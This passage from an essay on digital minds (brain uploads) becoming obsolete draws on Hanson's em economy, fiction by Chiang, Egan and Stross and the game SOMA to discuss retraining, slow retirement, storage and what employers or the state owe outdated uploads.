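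An em could lose its job long before its mind became rigid, though, while it was still highly skilled and learning, because an employer who can copy workers only needs a slightly better one. If a younger em is 1% more productive in a job that pays $21,000 a year, replacing a million copies of the older em gains $210 million a year, while training the younger one might cost $1 million.

Hanson sees one clear exception to decay. Some species that can live in many environments have kept adapting for vast stretches of time, even though every individual animal ages and dies. He suspects that preventing decay at some level of these species has required large evolutionary sacrifices. An em clan could try to imitate them by starting each generation of workers from a snapshot of their original at age twenty. The young snapshot would be as flexible as ever but out of date, so somebody would have to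 teach it what had happened since.

### Too slow to keep up

Running an upload slowly saves computing, but the outside world changes more in each of its days.

| Speed, compared with a human | Outside time per subjective day | Outside time per subjective century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 86 seconds | about 36 days |
| the same | 1 day | 100 years |
| 1/1,000 | about 2.7 years | 100,000 years |
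| 1/1,000,000 | about 2,700 years | 100 million years |

An upload running at a thousandth of human speed would take about six weeks to experience a lunch hour. A king's twenty-year reign would last about a week of its subjective time, and the two hundred years that cut a Struldbrugg off from his neighbours would last 73 days.

Suppose that keeping up with a profession takes 100 hours of study for each calendar year of change. A person who sleeps eight hours a night has about 5,800 waking hours a year, which leaves plenty of time for work. An upload running at a thousandth of human speed has fewer than six waking hours a year, so it would fall further behind even if it did nothing but study. To keep up, it would have to run at about a sixtieth of human speed, and even then it would have no time left for work.

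Faster economic growth would raise that minimum. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while Hanson's em economy doubles in about a month. If the amount to learn rises in proportion, keeping up would take about 28,000 hours of study per calendar year. A mind at human speed doesn't have that many hours, and would need to run nearly five times faster just to do the studying. This estimate is crude, since an economy can double by building more of the same computers, but it helps explain why Hanson expects ems that run at less than about a thousand times human speed to see their jobs change before their careers end.

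Retired ems could run far more slowly than this. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle figure of a ten-billionth. At the middle figure, about 317 years pass outside for each second the upload experiences. Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two, which this retiree would experience as less than a hundredth of a second. Grace remarks that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". Even a retiree in excellent mental health would miss everything that happened in the era.

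### Bringing a mind up to date

In the earlier example, a power company starts an engineer's thirty-year-old snapshot to repair an old reactor. The snapshot's age is an advantage for this job, because she may know the reactor better than anyone alive. But she doesn't know the current safety rules, the tools her colleagues use, or what has happened to her family.

The easiest remedy is a briefing. In an afternoon of subjective time, somebody could explain the new rules, tell her the year and show her how to order parts. This can work well when she mostly lacks content in Hanson's sense, but less well when a change undermines things she has taken for granted all her life, such as the idea that only one of her exists.

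An honest briefing also includes bad news. Her parents are probably dead, and her original may be too. If the company needs 300 instances and starts each from the old snapshot, 300 people will hear this for the first time. It could instead brief one instance, give her time to recover, and start the others from a copy of her saved after that. Only one instance would then go through the shock, though every copy would remember it. The operators in "Lena" avoid the problem by making up a happier history, but this leaves the worker still wrong about the world.

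If the company wants her to design new reactors, she will need retraining. At 100 hours of study for each missing year, catching up on thirty years would take 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks at 40 hours a week. Including nights and weekends, that is 12,600 subjective hours, which she could get through in less than 13 hours of real time by running at a thousand times human speed. At the invented price of $1 per subjective hour, the computing would cost $12,600, and the company could spread that over all her later copies.

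It is nearly a year and a half of life for her. A human teacher's one-minute answer would take almost 17 hours of her time to arrive, so she would have to study alone or with other fast uploads. Retraining also makes her older, so if Hanson is right, it uses up some of the flexibility that made her worth retraining. Like MMAcevedo's language students, she might come out too exhausted to be worth saving.

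The company could reduce the ageing by keeping one instance that only studies. Each year, the company would save a new fork of her and send copies out to work. If she studied for 100 hours a year, she would use up two and a half weeks of subjective life per calendar year, so a century of flexibility could last about 2,000 calendar years. In Hanson's em economy, it would last about seven years, which is longer than he expects the era to last. If this worked, companies would seldom need to scan anyone new. But she would spend a century being retrained for jobs that only her copies do, and she might lose the judgement that comes from practice.

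Editing an uploaded reactor engineer's brain directly might save her from having to study thirty years of reactor design. But nobody knows how to do this, and it would go far beyond the small tweaks that Hanson allows for. A participant in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a 2016 mailing-list discussion, compared the problem to making old software young again by reorganising its code, which programmers find very hard and only partly succeed in doing. Another argued that brains divide into usable parts more easily than this suggests. Engineers can already use a few hundred electrodes and some software to bypass several brain regions and move a limb. But understanding a reactor is very different from moving a limb, since her knowledge of reactors may depend on memories from all over her life.

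Even successful editing could harm her considerably. She would remember conclusions without having worked them out, and she couldn't tell which of her opinions the company had inserted along with the facts. A large enough edit might replace so much of her that, by Parfit's measure, only a little of what matters in survival would remain, so the company might have disposed of the original engineer to get an up-to-date one.

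A fresh scan avoids these difficulties by recording a mind that is already up to date. If the engineer's original is alive, still practising and willing, a new scan of her will include the last thirty years. Her mind will also be thirty years older, so a company that wants a flexible mind will prefer to scan somebody young. Hanson expects em makers to do this every few subjective centuries. If scanning still destroys the brain, each of these updates ends a young person's biological life.

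There may be few suitable young people to scan as replacements. In an em era of two years, workers would need replacing about seven times if their careers lasted three subjective centuries, and twenty times if they lasted one. No child born after the first em would be older than two by the end, so every young adult would have grown up in the old society and would know little about the new one. Em makers could emulate a child's brain and let it grow up at a thousand times human speed, which would take about a week, but only if they could reproduce how a brain develops. They would also be raising children, perhaps many of them, to select the best engineer.

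When a company gets a fresh scan, the engineer it already has on file knows as much as she did the day before, but the company has less reason to run her.

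## What becomes of outdated digital people in fiction?

Novelists have written more about digital people who are still running, or are restarted, after the world they knew has gone than about those left in storage when a company gets a newer scan. In their stories, a digital person needs more than up-to-date knowledge. She also needs a program that works on current computers, a speed at which others can talk to her, and somebody willing to pay for both.

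### When the platform closes

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about digital beings called digients. Wolfe (2010) points out in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang* that they are virtual pets that owners train and educate, not replicas of particular people, as uploads would be. A start-up called Blue Gamma grows them from an artificial genome, Neuroblast, and sells them to users of a virtual world called Data Earth. They begin life knowing almost nothing. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, teaches the company's own digients to talk and becomes attached to one called Jax, who has the body of a small copper robot.

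In the first year, 100,000 customers buy digients. But digients become more demanding as they grow up, and many owners suspend them, stopping the program but keeping the file. A digient called Tibo comes back after a month's suspension and insists that last month's outing was yesterday. When his friends finally convince him that a month has passed, he is sad. Jax explains to Ana that Tibo is upset about missing the month, not about missing the trip to the zoo.

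Blue Gamma runs out of money and closes. Ana takes Jax home, and her colleague Derek Brooks adopts two panda-shaped digients, Marco and Polo. Jax goes on learning for years through reading lessons and homework, and makes human friends who share his love of dancing. A gamer who meets him learns that his breed is "old, last generation", but Jax's mind still works well. The trouble starts when the company behind Data Earth can no longer afford to compete with a newer platform, Real Space, and merges Data Earth into it. Rival breeds have versions for Real Space, so their owners move them. Neuroblast has no such version, because Blue Gamma closed before Real Space existed.

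The remaining owners set up a private copy of Data Earth, and computing is now cheap enough for them to run dozens of its continents. Jax works as well there as he ever did, but almost everyone he knew has left, so he loses far more than an old video game does when a hobbyist runs it on an emulator. His dancing friends visit less and less because their events now take place on Real Space. Ana has him try controlling an avatar in Real Space from a keyboard, and he hates it.

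To move Jax, the owners need a port, a rewrite of the Neuroblast engine for the new platform. An upload could face the same problem, because a snapshot is useless without a program that can run it on computers people still have. Jax notices the resemblance and asks Ana about a video in which researchers upload a mouse. The mouse has a seizure and dies within a couple of subjective minutes, the longest any uploaded mammal has survived. Ana promises Jax that nobody will run him on an untested engine.

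The programmers' quotes for the port would be reasonable for a company with several hundred thousand customers, but the owners' group has shrunk to about twenty people. Chiang gives no figure, but at an invented price of $1 million, 300,000 customers would pay $3.33 each, while twenty owners would pay $50,000 each. Volunteer programmers prefer newer projects, and the few students who help work so slowly that Real Space will also be obsolete before they finish. A fundraiser tells Ana that the group can't register as a non-profit because it is raising money for particular individuals. Archives probably hold millions of other Neuroblast digients, but a port wouldn't help them unless somebody wanted to raise them.

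One owner proposes suspending all the digients for a year while the group saves money. Ana replies that she has never heard of anybody restarting a digient that had been suspended for more than six months.

### What the buyers want

The group also looks for corporate money. Polytope, a company that plans to breed obsessive digients as personal assistants, turns down a share of whatever the Neuroblast digients might earn, but offers Ana a well-paid job training its own digients. These are so hard to like that trainers must wear a patch that doses them with bonding chemicals. The job would require nothing of Jax, but it wouldn't pay for the port. Ana would let her employer alter her feelings in exchange for a chance to show its managers what Jax can do.

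Exponential Appliances makes household robots and spends some of its profits on research into superhuman intelligence. One of the two people it sends once ran a copy of Jax for a year and concluded that the breed would take forever to become useful. The other ends the talks when Ana admits that she wants Jax to become a legal person. "We aren't looking for superintelligent employees, we're looking for superintelligent products," he tells her. Jax would have to become a genius and give up any claim to be treated as a person to suit Exponential.

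Binary Desire, which makes sex dolls, would pay for the whole port in return for the right to sell copies of the digients, while the owners would keep the ones they have raised. The company would train each digient for at least two years and edit its reward map, which determines what it enjoys, so that it falls in love with a particular customer. This would take months, with technicians repeatedly restoring the digient to earlier saves and trying different adjustments until the bond was firm. The operator who resets a surgeon until she agrees to a bad contract uses the same method of resetting and retrying. Binary Desire promises to keep the safeguards that limit a digient's pain, but its representative warns that other companies' contracts will probably let them resell digients with those safeguards switched off, and one firm already sells digient torture.

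Marco wants to accept Binary Desire's offer. He argues that Blue Gamma made him like everything he likes now, so he sees nothing wrong with another company doing the same if he agrees beforehand. One copy of him could work for Binary Desire while another became a corporation, a form of legal personhood that one owner has already obtained for his digient. Ana thinks a digient needs some experience of love and paid work before making such a permanent choice. Derek agrees at first, but then he sees that the digients can't get that experience while they are stuck in an empty world. Marco may therefore always be too sheltered to consent to the deal that would get him out.

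Derek signs, partly to spare Ana the job with the patch, though he hides this reason from her. The deal will pay for everybody's move, and in return a company will decide whom Marco's copies love. Ana is heartbroken for Marco and angry with Derek, but the port begins, and the novella ends with her telling Jax to do his homework. Chiang doesn't show what happens to the copies.

### Why years of care matter so much

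After the meeting with Exponential, Ana works out why the company can't have the good judgement, ability to cope with the real world and talent for solving new problems that it wants. She believes that these come only from experience, and that experience is "algorithmically incompressible", meaning that no shorter process gives the same result, so twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to develop.

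A digient also needs people to bring it up during those years. In the novella, researchers leave groups of copied digients alone on fast-running islands with plenty to read. Most of the groups gradually lose the skills their owners taught them, and none begins to build the civilisation the researchers hoped for.

A digient develops its judgement over years of living, in which it has hopes, sees some of them fail, tells lies and finds out that others have lied to it. Copying such a digient is easy, but every copy starts with all of that experience, so Ana concludes that each one deserves some respect. She argues that the upbringing that makes a digient worth buying also gives the buyer obligations to it.

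The argument applies easily to uploads. A hospital that buys a snapshot of a surgeon's mind acquires a person, and it benefits from the years that her parents, teachers and patients have already spent helping her develop.

Ana's weakest claim is that there are no shortcuts. In the novella, a trainer eventually produces Andro, an obsessive digient who will act as anybody's personal assistant, and a software company sells hundreds of thousands of copies. Andro took years to train too, but he is valuable without Jax's breadth, and nobody suggests making him a legal person. Chiang leaves open whether companies that only want their appointments managed have avoided Ana's problem by creating a mind too narrow to be owed much, or whether they owe Andro the same respect and are ignoring it.

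He also recognizes that a duty does little to raise money. Ana reflects that only somebody motivated by love would invest so much for so little return. She is about as devoted a guardian as Jax could wish for, but she can't afford to move him. Another guardian, Derek, worries about who would look after Marco and Polo if they were still running after his death, and thinks it might be kinder to have them suspended.

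### Too slow for the outside world

The uploads in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), called Copies, are out of step with living people because their minds run at a different speed. In the prologue, set in 2045, a Copy of Paul Durham wakes knowing that his mind runs seventeen times slower than a human brain. If his original bought him a robot body, the Copy would see people only as a "lightning-fast blur".

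Nearly all Copies come from people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15% of those decide, usually within hours of waking, that they can't live like this. Every Copy of a young, healthy person has ended itself. Durham's four earlier Copies all did so within fifteen subjective minutes, so he has secretly removed the fifth's ability to do the same. The fifth Copy can't bear how slowly he runs, and he also hates being shut in while the other Durham spends his money and sleeps with his girlfriend.

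The Copy does see one advantage in being slow, because better computers will seem to arrive seventeen times sooner. A ten-year wait would feel like about seven months. But according to Fantasy Literature's *Permutation City*, computing power grows scarcer and more expensive in the novel, and Copies who can't pay for it stop running until there is some to spare.

As Strata of the World (2018) explains, the richest Copies have private computers and trust funds to pay for them. The rest depend on a global market in computing power. The poorest live in virtual slums, run only when computing power is cheapest, and are tens or hundreds of times slower than people outside.

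| Speed, compared with a human | Time outside during an eight-hour shift | What a year outside feels like |
|---|---|---|
| 1/17 | nearly 6 days | about 3 weeks |
| 1/100 | about a month | less than 4 days |
| 1/500 | about 5½ months | about 17½ hours |

Few employers would wait a month for a day's work, so the poor Copies can't earn the money to run faster. Hanson's working ems, by contrast, can run faster than the humans they compete with.

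Some of the poorer Copies, who call themselves the Solipsist Nation, stop trying to keep up and argue that the outside world no longer needs to matter to them. If a Copy never speaks to anyone outside, it makes no difference to him whether his next thought takes a second or a week. One of them, Peer, lets software choose new passions for him and happily spends ages carving table legs. Falling behind is no longer a problem for him, but he still needs a computer that belongs to someone in the outside world.

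Durham later offers sixteen rich Copies a way to escape that dependence. According to Danny Reviews' *Permutation City*, he plans to start a simulated universe, run it for a few minutes and switch it off, believing it will carry on by itself with effectively unlimited computing power. In the novel he is right, and his customers never have to worry about the price of computing again, though most readers would probably expect such a plan to buy only a few minutes of it. Their city eventually collapses for another reason. Intelligent creatures have evolved in a simulated world alongside it, and once they explain their own existence without a creator, the laws that hold the city together begin to fail.

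### Refugees on Saturn

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the human mind itself goes out of date. Machine intelligences take apart the inner planets to build more computers, and they trade with one another in a system called Economy 2.0, which no unaltered human can follow. Retraining wouldn't help, because people would have to alter their minds so much to take part that they would hardly be human.

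Many of the remaining humans live around Saturn. According to HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, the last stories in the book involve Sirhan, a young man whose home floats in the planet's upper atmosphere, and his family's attempt to leave the solar system while they can. Meanwhile the machines send people from earlier centuries to Saturn. The machines reconstructed these people from surviving records rather than scans, so a newcomer may remember dying although she has never been alive before. A guide for new arrivals explains this and what has happened to the planets.

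The newcomers on Saturn are much worse off than MMAcevedo, who can still do useful work forty years after his scan. A newcomer from the seventeenth century would have no trade that anyone needed and would have to start by learning what a computer is. The people already on Saturn, who are refugees themselves, have to make room for her without help from the machines that created her.

Stross intended this future as "a horrible warning", as he wrote in the MetaFilter thread *I am just a science fiction writer*, though his fans sometimes take it for a utopia. He thought the readers who miss the warning are nearly all technology enthusiasts who accept Silicon Valley's ideas uncritically. He described the survivors as living "like rats in the walls". The comparison is a good one because, however comfortable they are, they live in gaps in something built for others, and nobody will ask them before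 tearing it down.

### A scan from 2015

The horror game *SOMA* (2015), by the Swedish studio Frictional Games, begins with a graduate student named David Munshi scanning Simon Jarrett, who has brain damage from a car crash. According to the unsigned *Timeline of events in SOMA*, Munshi plans to run simulations on the scan to work out a treatment. TheGamer reports that Simon's condition became critical within a month, and that before he died he asked Munshi to keep the scan so that it could at least help others.

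Simon's copy remembers sitting down for the scan and then finds himself in a ruined research station on the floor of the Atlantic. It is 2104, and a comet has wiped out life on the surface. He is a scan running in a dead crew member's body, and one of his first thoughts is that somebody is playing a joke on him (Bullet Points Monthly, 2024). The machine that runs the station started him in a misguided attempt to preserve human life. *SOMA and I* (Blog of the APA, 2018) observes that Simon doesn't seem to have thought about his copy when he agreed to the scan. He did want to help others, but neither he nor Munshi could have imagined that the scan would be used this way.

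In *SOMA*, Simon is 89 years out of date, but this hardly matters because almost no society is left and he has no job to lose. His only friend, Catherine Chun, is also a scan, made from a dead crew member, and she tells him most of what he needs to know. The living Catherine died trying to launch the ARK, which The Punished Backlog's *Revisiting SOMA 10 Years Later* describes as a digital black box of human brain scans that would exist forever in space. Simon agrees to launch it if he can go too.

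Simon misunderstands copying. He comes to believe it works like a coin toss, with some chance that he will wake up as the copy. According to an analysis from Tampere University, Catherine knows this is false but uses the idea to keep him going. At the end, one Simon wakes in the ARK's sunny virtual world, while the other is still at the bottom of the sea, screaming at Catherine until her hardware fails.

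His age may not explain this, since better education in 2104 might not have helped him. Several of the station's crew killed themselves immediately after their scans because they hoped it would let them carry on as their copies.

Simon also treats another scan much as the operators in "Lena" treat MMAcevedo. He and Catherine need a security code that only a dead crew member, Brandon Wan, knew. They start Wan's scan in a simulated room, stop it when he panics, and restart it in different surroundings until he trusts what he sees and tells them the code.

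### Five fates

| What happens to them | Examples | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody goes on using them | MMAcevedo in "Lena" | the operators, but only for computing |
| Their owners stop running them | most Neuroblast digients, Copies without money | almost nobody |
| Guardians look after them | Jax | Ana, the other owners and Marco's copies |
| They withdraw into a private world | the Solipsist Nation, Durham's customers, the ARK's passengers | the Copies themselves, or people who paid in advance |
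| People consult them about the past | MMAcevedo again, Brandon Wan | whoever wants the information |

Most of Chiang's digients end up in storage, and most real uploads probably would too, because storage costs almost nothing and nobody has to make a final decision. Storage is hard to write about, since a stopped file has no experiences to describe. When the man from Exponential mentions the copy of Jax he once owned, Ana realises that an archive somewhere holds a baby Jax who still knows this man as his owner.

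A stored mind can become more valuable with time, at least to historians, as MMAcevedo does. But historians may want only a few people from each period, and they may want to ask one fresh instance after another the same questions. In Stross's fiction, machines instead use the historical record to make people, and then have no further use for them.

Private worlds look like the happiest solution because people who no longer deal with the outside can't be too slow or old-fashioned for it, but those people can still be very vulnerable. The Solipsist Nation depends on the price of computing, and if the ARK breaks down, nobody is left to repair it. Jax also has a private world, and he hates it because he didn't choose to leave his friends.

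The stories also differ on whether anyone could have prevented the obsolescence. It is most clearly a decision about money in Chiang's story, where programmers have named a price for saving Jax's social life. In Egan's, technical limits keep even the richest Copies to a seventeenth of human speed, but Copies who can pay less run as slowly as a five-hundredth. In "Lena", nobody could have stopped language from changing, but employers choose a free old scan over an expensive new one.

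Stross comes closest to treating obsolescence as a fact of nature, because no amount of money would let an unaltered person understand Economy 2.0. But people built the first machines, and his warning would be pointless if they had no choice. In *SOMA*, the comet is a natural disaster, but somebody chose to keep Simon's scan for 89 years without deciding who could start it or what they should tell him.

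Chiang describes the decline of Data Earth as if it were geology, with continents eroding and islands sinking under "a rising tide of consumer indifference". To Jax it might as well be a natural disaster, since he can do nothing about it. But a few hundred thousand customers could have funded his move by paying a small amount each, and most of them had already switched their digients off.

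## What is owed to a digital person who is no longer useful?

Ana pays for Jax's computer because she loves him. An outdated worker may have nobody like Ana, so the worker's future depends on whether somebody has a duty to pay for it. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists responsibility for an emulated mind's wellbeing among the questions people must settle before the technology matures.

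Suppose a shipping company buys a scan of Nora, a 45-year-old customs broker, and runs 200 copies of her at human speed. Ten years later, customs rules have changed so much that the company replaces all 200 copies with copies of a younger broker. At an invented price of $1 per subjective hour, each copy of Nora costs about $8,800 a year to run. Keeping all 200 running would cost about $1.75 million a year, and the company has no work for them.

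### Because somebody made her

The company could argue that the copies have no grounds for complaint, since they exist only because it wanted customs brokers, and ten years of life is better than none. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza test this argument with the case of a robot that has human abilities and costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and he tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had.

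Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple who raise a happy son until his ninth birthday, then kill him painlessly because they would rather buy a boat. The couple wouldn't have had a child if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, so by the owner's reasoning the boy has nothing to resent either. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that making a mind like ours is about as serious and irrevocable as having a child, and that whoever does it must support the new person, or at least send them into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life.

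Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that the comparison with parents and children is weaker for a mind that starts out mature. Nora's copies were forty-five when they started, and parents don't usually support their middle-aged children. But a grown child can leave home and look for work, while a copy of Nora can't leave the computer, and the one trade she knows no longer exists in the form she learned.

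The company owes the most on this ground, because it decided to start the copies and how many to start. Bostrom and Shulman place the obligation both on a mind's original developer and on whoever causes a particular instance to exist, which would include the firm that scanned Nora. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who buy and start such a mind, or adopt one, take on similar burdens, so anyone who bought the copies would also be responsible. The original Nora agreed to the scan, but her obligation is weaker because she had no say in how many copies the company started.

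### Because somebody profited, or promised

The copies also earned money for the company. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that powerful AI systems may deserve compensation for the great benefits they bring others, and that developers could store early systems and pay them later. If the company kept $50,000 a year of each Nora's earnings for ten years, each has a claim to $500,000, which would be enough to run her for 57 years at human speed.

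If the company paid her a fair wage, it can say it owes her nothing more. In Hanson's economy, competition would also have passed most of the gain from her work on to customers as lower prices, and only a tax could collect any of it from thousands of importers. A claim based on past work also doesn't help anyone who was never useful. When a firm trains a hundred copies of John and keeps one, the other ninety-nine have earned it nothing directly, but they need computers as much as the one it kept.

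A promise would be easier to enforce. Suppose the company set up a $500,000 pension fund before the scan. Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would have to change for people who are copied after signing. He asked whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property, and what inactive backups would get. If 200 Noras share the fund equally, each receives $2,500, enough for about fifteen weeks. The company could also reset a copy to a snapshot from before the promise, and she wouldn't know she had a pension to claim.

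Chomanski notes that if uploading preserved personal identity, people could hire agencies before the scan to protect their emulated lives. This wouldn't help anyone whose scan was stolen.

### Because she can't manage alone

Suppose the shipping company goes bankrupt, and a firm that rents out computers finds 200 copies of Nora running on its machines. The firm didn't make them, profit from their work or promise them anything, but it can switch them off tonight, and nobody else can keep them running.

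Someone who finds a baby on the doorstep has to take it in and call for help, but doesn't have to raise it. The rental firm's duty seems similar. It shouldn't delete the Noras to free disk space, and it should find out who is responsible for them, but their dependence on the firm doesn't by itself oblige it to pay to run them for the next fifty years.

Chomanski's agencies wouldn't help the Noras, because the Noras can't pay. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, he proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, which would give people a reason to look for abuse. The same rule could protect retired workers with no money. Chomanski concedes that these outsiders would profit when abuse occurred, and he suggests that insurers might help limit the temptation this creates. To decide such a case, a court would still have to know what the owner owed the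 retired worker.

### Because she is a person

The remaining argument for a duty to Nora applies regardless of her history with anyone. A society that wouldn't let a biological woman of fifty-five starve needs a reason to let the power run out for a copy with the same feelings and abilities. Bostrom and Shulman propose that a mind's moral status should not depend on the material it runs on or how it came into existence. This duty would fall on the state and on the citizens who vote for its policies.

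It is the only ground that covers everyone, including stolen copies and rejected trainees, but a state could not afford to support everyone for long without controlling copying. If the state guaranteed every upload $8,800 a year, a company that started a million copies would add $8.8 billion to the annual bill. Bostrom and Shulman say a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, not just in the very long run. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into a million people on 1 November. Each collects an unemployment benefit, and two days later they merge back into one being, which keeps all the payments.

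It is probably fairest for whoever starts an instance to pay first, because only they can decide not to start another. The state would pay if the company had gone bankrupt or nobody could find it. Some workers could be entitled to more than this minimum because of the profit they made or the promises they were given, but people who never earned anything shouldn't get less.

### Bringing her up to date

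Retraining would help Nora with more than work. She could follow the news, understand a contract and judge for herself what the company was offering. Even if the company only planned to store her, she would need an honest briefing to make a sensible choice about it.

The main fault with retraining is that updating 200 customs brokers doesn't create 200 jobs. The company already has a younger broker it can copy, and the retrained Noras would compete with her and with one another. They would also fall out of date again.

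If the company edited Nora's brain instead of teaching her, her approval afterwards would prove little. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could examine such changes and veto them. An operator would save Nora, edit a copy, and let the unedited Nora question the copy. This is a good safeguard against an employer who wants to remove her objections while updating her knowledge. But the unedited Nora may reject a change simply because it is unfamiliar, and she would be another outdated person who needs somewhere to live after the interview.

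### Keeping her at human speed

If somebody pays for Nora to go on running at the speed she is used to, she can keep her friends. She can also learn at her own pace and may find something useful to do after all. Human speed would also satisfy the right to live in real time, an idea that Sandberg raised in the talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

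In 2010 the article's writer proposed a list of rights that included a right not to be shut down against one's will, and he later wanted to add Sandberg's idea to it. Without that addition, the right not to be shut down would offer little protection. A company could keep Nora running at a billionth of human speed, so that she experienced about three seconds per century without ever being shut down.

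"Real time" has a clear meaning while most people are biological. In one of Hanson's cities, where the typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, Nora, running at human speed, would miss nearly three years of her neighbours' lives every day. If Sandberg's right is meant to let her take part in society, she needs to run as fast as the society does, which would cost about $8.8 million a year, a thousand times the cost of running her at human speed.

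Even at human speed, running retired uploads is expensive, because they need not die of old age. Running all 200 Noras for a century would cost about $175 million. The company would spend the same amount if they were still working, but it could then sell their work.

### Slow retirement

In Hanson's scenario, ems who can no longer compete retire to slower speeds. He expects running costs to fall in proportion to speed, at least down to a millionth of human speed, so running one worker at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as running a million retirees at a thousandth of human speed. The last column of the table uses the upper end of his guess for how long the em era will last.

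| Retirees' speed | Retirees on one fast worker's budget | Yearly cost of each | Time each lives in a two-year era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1,000 | about $8,800 | 2 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | about $8.80 | 17.5 hours |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 billion | less than 1 cent | 63 seconds |

An hour of experience costs $1 in every row. The million retirees live a combined total of about 2,000 subjective years, the same as the fast worker would have lived on the same budget. If Nora joined them when she got up one morning, the era would end before she had lived a full day. She would spend the rest of her retirement in the next era, and only if someone there kept paying for it.

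Slowness does help if she has savings and they grow while she waits. Suppose she has $1,000, enough for 1,000 hours at any speed, and the price of computing doesn't change. Her money earns a return r each year, and there is a chance q that war, theft or bankruptcy wipes her out. If she puts off spending it for a year, she can expect an average of

1,000 · (1 + r) · (1 − q) hours

With a 3% return and a 1% risk, that is 1,020 hours, so she gains a little by waiting. With a 5% risk, it is about 979, and she would do better to live those hours sooner. In Hanson's economy, savings that grew with the economy would double every month, so she would gain by waiting a month unless the chance of losing everything in that time was more than 50%. Slow retirement could be an excellent choice for an em who owns shares, but for one who owns nothing, it mainly makes her cheaper to keep each year.

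Hanson says the instability of em civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. If fast workers had one war or revolution per century of their own time, one would happen about every five weeks on the calendar. Nora would live through one every 53 minutes of her own time. If each had a 5% chance of destroying her, she would have only a 36% chance of surviving all twenty in the two-year era. Bostrom and Shulman have the same worry about biological humans. If upheavals came at digital speed, an ordinary human lifespan would contain an implausible number of them, so they conclude that people would need an extremely stable peace.

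Retirees would also have to rely on busy strangers to leave their property alone. In Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, Hanson recalls speaking to about seventy retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stops others from killing them and taking their things. He replies that there are also economic reasons to respect property. He was discussing biological humans living among ems, but the point should also apply to retired ems who own something. Workers who rob today's retirees have to expect the same when they retire. This gives much less protection to a retiree who owns nothing and lives on her old employer's computer. Hanson also compares retirees to ghosts, because people in virtual offices would see them only on request, so some retirees might disappear without anyone noticing.

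If spurs retired instead of ending, their numbers would grow quickly. A fast worker who made one spur an hour for twelve working hours a day, and retired them all, would have a million of them in twelve weeks. Together they would then cost as much to run as she did.

A state could require anyone who starts an instance to set aside money for its retirement. At a return of 3% above inflation, a fund of about $290 would pay to run Nora at a thousandth of human speed for as long as the investment lasted. That would add little to the cost of a worker who runs for ten years. But a spur costs only $1 for its hour of work, so a $290 deposit would make most spurs too expensive to start. Whether that would be a cruel waste or a proper protection depends on whether ending a spur is a death or only forgetting.

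Slow retirement would be less isolating if the operator ran Nora at human speed for one hour and then paused her for 999 hours. This schedule would cost the same and give her the same amount of life, but she could spend an hour talking to people outside about every six weeks. Friends who retired together could share a timetable. The schedule would satisfy part of Sandberg's right to real time for $8.80 a year.

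Besides slowing an emulation down, operators can save money by running it less accurately. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, discuss how an emulation's accuracy depends on what somebody will pay for. A simulation advances in small time steps, and halving their length typically doubles the computing. An operator could therefore halve Nora's bill by doubling the length of the steps, or save more by storing each number with less precision. She might become a little slower-witted with each cut, and her employer would have no reason to mind. Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards that include a minimum set of tests. To protect retirees, the tests would have to continue after the work stopped.

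### Storage until a better time

Storing Nora costs much less than running her, and it keeps every other option open. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving today's most advanced AI systems so that people can later try to revive them and improve their lives. Their suggested storage budget of 0.1% would come to $88 per copy for ten years of Nora, or $17,500 for all 200 copies.

Whether $88 is enough depends on how long the better time takes to arrive. At a 3% return, $88 would provide $2.64 a year for storage indefinitely. She would also need somebody with enough money to run her when she woke up, and a society that wanted to receive her.

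Bostrom and Shulman think future societies may owe something even to the dead, perhaps by carrying out their wishes or making replicas of them. They suggest past generations might receive more than 1% of humanity's share of future resources. Nora's claim seems stronger than that of someone who left only letters and photographs, because her file is a complete record of her.

The main fault of storage is that a stored person can't complain. If the company promises to restart Nora when times are better, it can put this off every year without breaking its promise.

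Cryonics has already faced the problem of funding long-term care for people who cannot earn money. Its practitioners freeze people soon after death in the hope that future doctors can revive and cure them. The first person frozen, James Bedford, has been in storage since January 1967, and nobody has yet been revived. In the 1970s, several bodies thawed in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, California, after relatives stopped paying and the man in charge ran short of money. Cryonics organisations now generally ask for payment in advance, often through life insurance, and invest part of it to fund long-term care.

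Writers on cryonics have also considered what it would be like to wake up after everyone you knew had died. In *Cryoethics* (2009), the philosopher David Shaw includes the objection that reviving a patient would be no kindness, because she might have no friends, no useful skill and only a poor understanding of the people around her. He also includes the costs to the society that revives her.

Defenders of cryonics usually reply that people already survive losses of this kind. Refugees arrive in countries where they know nobody and can't speak the language, and some people in their nineties have outlived their entire families. Most of them want to go on living. Friends and relatives could also arrange to be frozen and revived together. Shaw concludes that it may be imprudent not to sign up, since the cost is fairly small and the possible benefit is so large.

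These replies only partly help Nora. A cryonics patient chose storage because she was dying, whereas Nora was well when the company stored her. The people who revive the patient will presumably do it for her sake, but whoever restarts Nora may want a cheap clerk. A refugee can also find others from home. The company could give Nora something similar by reviving her with people she knew, but she might not want 199 copies of herself as companions. She would need somebody to spend time with her, as Chiang's guardians do, as well as an up-to-date history book.

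### People who were never useful

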